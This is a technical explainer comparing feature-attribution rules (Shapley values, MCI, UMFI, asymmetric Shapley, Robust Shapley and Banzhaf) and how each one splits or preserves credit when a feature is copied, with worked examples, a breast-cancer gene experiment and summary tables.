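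Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features whose correlation r is 0.6, where the outcome depends only on the first. Conditional SAGE still credits the second feature, which by exact calculation should receive r²/2, or 18%, of the explained variance. In a simulation with ten features, conditional SAGE and leave-one-covariate-in gave positive scores to an irrelevant feature, while the measures that satisfy the requirement gave it approximately zero.

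The zero scores from interventional SAGE and permutation importance depend on the assumption that the fitted model has learned to ignore redundant features. This assumption seems least likely to hold for near-copies, since fitted models often spread their weight among them. The framework doesn't cover exact copies, because Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no feature is an exact function of the others. They recommend removing repeated features or choosing one to represent each group beforehand.

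They also distinguish finding the truly informative features from finding a small set that predicts well. Keeping the top few features in any ranking doesn't control false discoveries, so an analyst who wants the truly informative features needs a statistical test. An analyst who wants a small predictive set can still use a ranking to choose candidate sets, then train a model on each and compare their accuracy on held-out data.

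## Which attribution rules avoid the split, and what do they give up?

No attribution rule can satisfy efficiency and symmetry and also leave every feature's score unchanged when someone copies a feature. Suppose a table has a single feature, worth 1. Efficiency gives it a score of 1. If someone adds a copy, each column alone is worth 1, and so are both together. Symmetry then requires the two columns to have equal scores, and efficiency requires those scores to add up to 1, so the original's score falls from 1 to 1/2.

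To avoid the split, a rule must give up efficiency, symmetry or unchanged scores. Dropping additivity or the null player axiom would not help, because the proof uses neither.

A weaker requirement is that the copies' total credit should stay the same. An analyst can meet it by treating exact copies as one player and dividing that player's Shapley value equally among the columns. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, but it must violate additivity because only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. It also treats features with a correlation of 0.999 as separate players, so adding a little noise to one copy can change the scores abruptly.

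### Giving up efficiency: the largest contribution

Marginal contribution feature importance (MCI), the score that Catav and colleagues propose, gives up efficiency. A feature's score is its largest marginal contribution to any coalition:

$$\text{MCI}(i)=\max_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here v(S) measures how well the features in S can predict the outcome, and Catav and colleagues assume that adding a feature never lowers it. They derive the formula from three axioms:

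- Marginal contribution: a feature scores at least as much as it adds to all the other features together.
- Elimination: removing some features never raises the score of a feature that remains.
- Minimalism: every score is as low as the other two axioms allow.

The formula follows from these axioms. If S is any coalition that doesn't contain feature i, we can remove all the features outside S except i. In the smaller table that remains, the marginal contribution axiom requires i to score at least v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). By the elimination axiom, putting the other features back can't lower i's score. This holds for every S, so i must score at least its largest marginal contribution, and minimalism sets the score equal to it.

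Copying a feature doesn't change any of these maximums. If j′ is a copy of j, replacing j′ with j in any coalition leaves its value the same, so the copy creates no new contribution values for other features. The copy adds as much as j does to coalitions without j and nothing to coalitions that already include j, so both features get j's original score.

In the example where y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), f1 adds the most information when f2 and f3 are already known, so its MCI score is 0.954 − 0.204 = 0.750 bits. The same calculation gives f2 and f3 scores of 0.954 − 0.704 = 0.250 bits each. With four copies of f1, every copy still scores 0.750 bits and ranks above f2 and f3, whereas Shapley values rank the copies below f2 and f3.

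The drawback is that the scores' total is no longer meaningful. They sum to 1.25 with one column for f1 and to 3.5 with four, although all the features together provide only 0.954 bits. Catav and colleagues prove that the scores of any set of features add up to at least the set's value.

A high MCI score also doesn't mean that a feature is worth keeping. If returns diminish, a feature contributes most when it is used alone, so its MCI score measures the information it carries about Y by itself. In the previous section's chain, MCI gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ scores of 1, 2 and 3 units of variance, even though X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. LOCO and MinShap give X₁ and X₂ zero.

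### How well does MCI rank genes?

Catav and colleagues tested MCI on gene activity data from 571 breast cancer patients, each with one of four subtypes. They used 50 genes, some with a known link to the disease. To value a set of genes, they trained a logistic regression on it and measured its prediction error on held-out patients. They then estimated MCI and Shapley values from 32,768 random orders of the genes.

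The quality scores below are higher when known cancer genes rank near the top, and their maximum is 1. To measure stability, Catav and colleagues duplicated each method's top gene three times and compared the rankings before and after. A stability score of 0 means the ranking did not change.

| Score | Quality of top 3 | Quality of top 10 | Change in top 3 | Change in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
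| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Shapley value | 0.77 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Value of the gene alone | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOCO | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Copying the gene BCL11A in the dataset lowered its Shapley rank and moved the third-ranked gene to first place. The top of the MCI ranking stayed stable, as expected, because copying a feature can't change exact MCI scores. Catav and colleagues suspect that estimation noise caused the small changes further down.

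The simplest score, the value of each gene alone, did about as well as MCI. Catav and colleagues infer that the genes in this dataset have few important interactions. The experiment supports MCI over Shapley values for this purpose, but it gives little reason to search through coalitions instead of testing one gene at a time.

They also repeated the copying test on six public datasets, including medical, credit and online shopping records. The top feature's Shapley value fell every time, but the feature lost first place only in the heart disease and wine quality data. In the other four, its original lead was large enough to keep it first. MCI scores hardly changed in any of the datasets.

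### Where taking the maximum goes wrong

MCI works for a whole dataset, but its explanations of individual cases do not, in general, agree with the global result. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) prove that when each coalition's global value is the average of its local values, each feature's global MCI score is not, in general, the average of its local scores.

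MCI's average local score can differ from its global score, as the three small games used earlier to illustrate copying show. Suppose that either A or B is enough for a payoff of 1 in half of all cases, while both are necessary in the other half. A's largest contribution is 1 in every case, so its average local MCI score is 1. But averaging the coalition values gives the additive game, in which A adds 1/2 whether or not B is present, so its global MCI score is 1/2. A's Shapley value is 1/2 in all three games, and its local average matches its global score because Shapley values are additive. MCI gives up both additivity and efficiency.

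Harel and colleagues also find a conflict for SHAP. They require that when a model predicts perfectly, each feature has the same importance in the model as in the data. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, a perfect model may use only one column, although both are equally informative. This conflict seems to depend on the value function, because the conditional value function gives exact copies equal credit whichever column the model uses.

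Harel and colleagues give an example of a misleading score that applies to both MCI and Shapley values. Smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. A researcher has data on gum and earaches but not smoking. Earache alone doesn't help predict cancer. But a person who chews gum without having an earache is more likely to smoke, so earache helps predict cancer once gum is known. Earache receives half of this contribution as its Shapley value and all of it as its MCI score. Harel and colleagues say that avoiding such mistakes requires additional information about the world.

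### Removing shared information first

Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose a successor to MCI, called UMFI. To score a feature, they first remove from all the other features any information they share with it. The score is what the feature adds to what remains:

$$\text{UMFI}(i)=v(R_i\cup\{i\})-v(R_i)$$

where R_i is the set of altered features. One way to obtain R_i is to subtract from every other feature the part that a linear regression can predict from feature i. An exact copy of i then becomes a column of zeros, so it doesn't reduce i's score. Copying any other feature only repeats information already in R_i.

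This method can also avoid the earache mistake. If gum chewing is roughly the sum of a smoking effect and an earache effect, subtracting the earache effect leaves the smoking effect, so earaches then add nothing to the prediction of cancer. Janssen and colleagues prove that UMFI gives a positive score exactly when a feature and the outcome are linked by a causal path or a common cause, provided the data are jointly normal and causal effects do not cancel out exactly.

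They also show that MCI can miss interactions between correlated features. In one simulation, X₁ and X₂ affected the outcome both separately and through an interaction, while X₃ and X₄ had only separate effects. The features within each pair were correlated. MCI gave all four features similar scores. X₁'s part in the interaction counted only when X₁ joined a coalition containing X₂, but X₂ already provided some of the information in X₁, which lowered X₁'s contribution there. UMFI correctly scored X₁ and X₂ higher than X₃ and X₄.

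Janssen and colleagues also ran a test on real data, using the same 50 breast cancer genes. They kept the ten genes with a known link to the disease and shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients so that those 40 could carry no real information. They counted a gene as important if its median score over 200 runs was above zero.

| Method | Known genes detected | Shuffled genes given zero | Spread of scores between runs | Features processed in an hour |
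|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, coalitions of up to two genes | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 6.6% | 130 |
| UMFI, linear regression | 10 of 10 | 39 of 40 | 41.9% | About 4,000 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 10 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 28.5% | About 3,000 |

Optimal transport can also remove shared information. The spread is the interquartile range of the scores relative to their median. Without the limit on coalition size, MCI processed only 19 features in an hour.

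MCI's 20% accuracy on this test understates its performance. MCI scores each feature by the largest of many noisy estimates, which is almost always above zero even if the feature is useless, so it was bound to fail a test that required scores of exactly zero. All the methods ranked the known genes in a similar order. However, an analyst needs a threshold or a statistical test before treating a positive MCI score as evidence.

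UMFI's guarantees require removing all of the shared information. Neither removal method did this on a dataset of river catchments with more strongly related features, although Janssen and colleagues still found the scores reasonably accurate.

### Giving up symmetry: causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020), keep the fixed total and give up symmetry. Instead of averaging over all orders of arrival equally, they let the analyst choose a weight w(π) for each order π:

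$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where P_i^π is the set of players that arrive before i in that order. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom hold for each order separately, so they also hold for any such average.

Frye and colleagues favour root causes by giving equal weight to every order in which known causes come before their effects, and no weight to other orders. If C is an exact copy of B and a known effect of it, C always comes after B and receives no credit.

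Kumar and colleagues state that adding C then leaves the credits of A and B unchanged, but this isn't true in general with the weights just described. A comes before B in only one of the three orders that put B before C (ABC, BAC and BCA), whereas without C it came first in half of the orders. In the example with v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 10, A's credit therefore rises from 6 to 6.67 and B's falls from 4 to 3.33, the same total that B and C would have shared under symmetry. Requiring C to come after A as well leaves only ABC and BAC, which restores the original credits.

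Frye and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. One in 495 of the possible orders does this. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, which accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy. That is substantial, because the network was 85% accurate and always predicting the larger income class would be 76% accurate.

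This result shows how much information sex provides before marital status, occupation and working hours are known. Marital status and a person's relationship to the rest of the household are also closely correlated, but both were in the later group. The method imposed no order within that group, so these two features could still share credit.

Placing a feature first can reduce its credit when features are complementary. If a cause and an effect are both necessary for a payoff of 1, the cause adds nothing when it arrives first, so its credit falls from 1/2 under symmetry to 0. This is a counterexample to Frye and colleagues' claim that features placed first receive at least as much credit as they would under symmetry.

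Reversing the order can help an auditor check whether a difference in outcomes has an unfair cause. Frye and colleagues simulated a college that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because women applied more often to a competitive department. Gender received zero credit when it had to come after department in the order. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record, and gender received clearly positive credit. Ordinary Shapley values cannot separate these cases, because they give gender some credit in both. The test depends on a prior judgement that choice of department is a fair reason for the difference.

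A third experiment used one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, to detect epileptic seizures. Shapley values spread credit across the whole recording, whereas asymmetric Shapley values computed in time order fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Classifiers trained on only the early steps were almost as accurate as those that also used later ones. But the recordings began at arbitrary moments, so their first steps were not special. Reversing the order would presumably have given most of the credit to the last steps.

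Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to assumptions a significant limitation. Even when analysts agree that B causes C, putting causes first gives B all of the copies' credit, while putting effects first gives it all to C. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that wrong causal assumptions would defeat the purpose, and advise users to have an expert check them. They regard this as a tradeoff for flexibility. For height in centimetres and inches, even an expert can't supply a causal order, because neither column causes the other.

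### Paying less for copies

The Robust Shapley value of Han and colleagues keeps symmetry, additivity and the null player axiom, but it can distribute less than the full total. It is designed for submodular games, where players contribute most when they come early in the random ordering. A seller who copies her data gains because one of the copies is more likely to come early. Early players join small coalitions, so the rule gives less weight to contributions made there.

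With n players, if a coalition's size is below ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋, the Robust Shapley value replaces its ordinary weight with

$$\frac{\lceil (n-1)/2\rceil!\;\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor!}{n!}$$

which is the weight of a middle-sized coalition and the smallest that any coalition has. The brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. With one or two players, nothing changes. With three, the weight of the empty coalition falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Han and colleagues prove that no player in a submodular game can then gain by copying itself.

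The Banzhaf value, an older rule that gives every coalition equal weight, has the same protection. One extra copy leaves the combined total for a player and its copies unchanged, and k extra copies multiply it by (k + 1)/2^k. Here is each rule's total for all the columns carrying one feature, when that feature is worth 1 and there are no other features.

| Columns | Shapley total | Robust Shapley total | Banzhaf total |
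|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/126 | 5/256 |

These rules make sense in a data market, where the aim is to discourage copying. When used to measure importance, they make attribution dilution much worse. Under the Robust Shapley value, ten columns that record the same informative feature receive less than 1% of its value in total.

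The Robust Shapley value also depends on irrelevant columns. If A and B are copies worth 1, each receives 1/2. Adding a column of random numbers raises the number of features, n, to 3 and lowers the shares of A and B to 1/3 each, although the new column receives nothing. Their ordinary Shapley values stay at 1/2.

### Should copies share credit equally?

The main argument for equal credit is that coalition values give no reason to prefer one copy to another. Any difference in their scores must come from outside information, such as a causal order, the cost of measuring each feature or the order of the columns in the table. Some of this information may be useful, but someone has to supply and defend it.

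Catav and colleagues use their protein example to argue that a mechanism should not look less important because a scientist measures it more often. They argue that correlated genes are equally important to a scientist because they carry the same information about a disease, but that an engineer checking a model needs to know which genes it uses.

These arguments are compatible. The case for equal credit supports symmetry, which MCI also satisfies because it gives all copies the same score. Scores shrink only when a rule combines equal credit with a fixed total, so the scientist's objection is to efficiency, the requirement that scores add up to that total.

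Efficiency is hard to give up when there is an amount to divide, such as a seller's share of revenue or the gap between one applicant's score and the average. A scientist who asks how strongly each protein is associated with a disease has no such amount. The objection seems right in that case, and Shapley values are a poor choice unless the scientist first groups the related measurements into one player.

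But under MCI, four copies of f1 would take the top four places in the ranking. A laboratory with the budget for four experiments would then test one mechanism four times and never reach f2 or f3. It couldn't detect this from the scores alone, because two features with high MCI scores may repeat or complement each other. Catav and colleagues suggest also reporting the coalition in which a feature makes its largest contribution. This gives some context, but the scientist still has to work out which measurements belong together.

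### One copied feature under each rule

The table below applies each rule to the example with v(A) = 4, v(B) = 2 and v(AB) = 10, after adding C as an exact copy of B. Without C, MCI gives A and B scores of 8 and 6, and every other rule in the table gives them 6 and 4. The table omits UMFI because it requires the data themselves, not just the coalition values.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum | What the rule gives up |
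|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 10 | Unchanged scores |
| Copies as one player, then an equal split | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | Additivity, unchanged scores for the copies |
| MCI | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 | Efficiency, additivity |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, C after B | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0 | 10 | Symmetry, unchanged scores |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, C after A and B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | Symmetry |
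| Robust Shapley value | 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 8.67 | Efficiency, unchanged scores |
| Banzhaf value | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 | Efficiency, unchanged scores |
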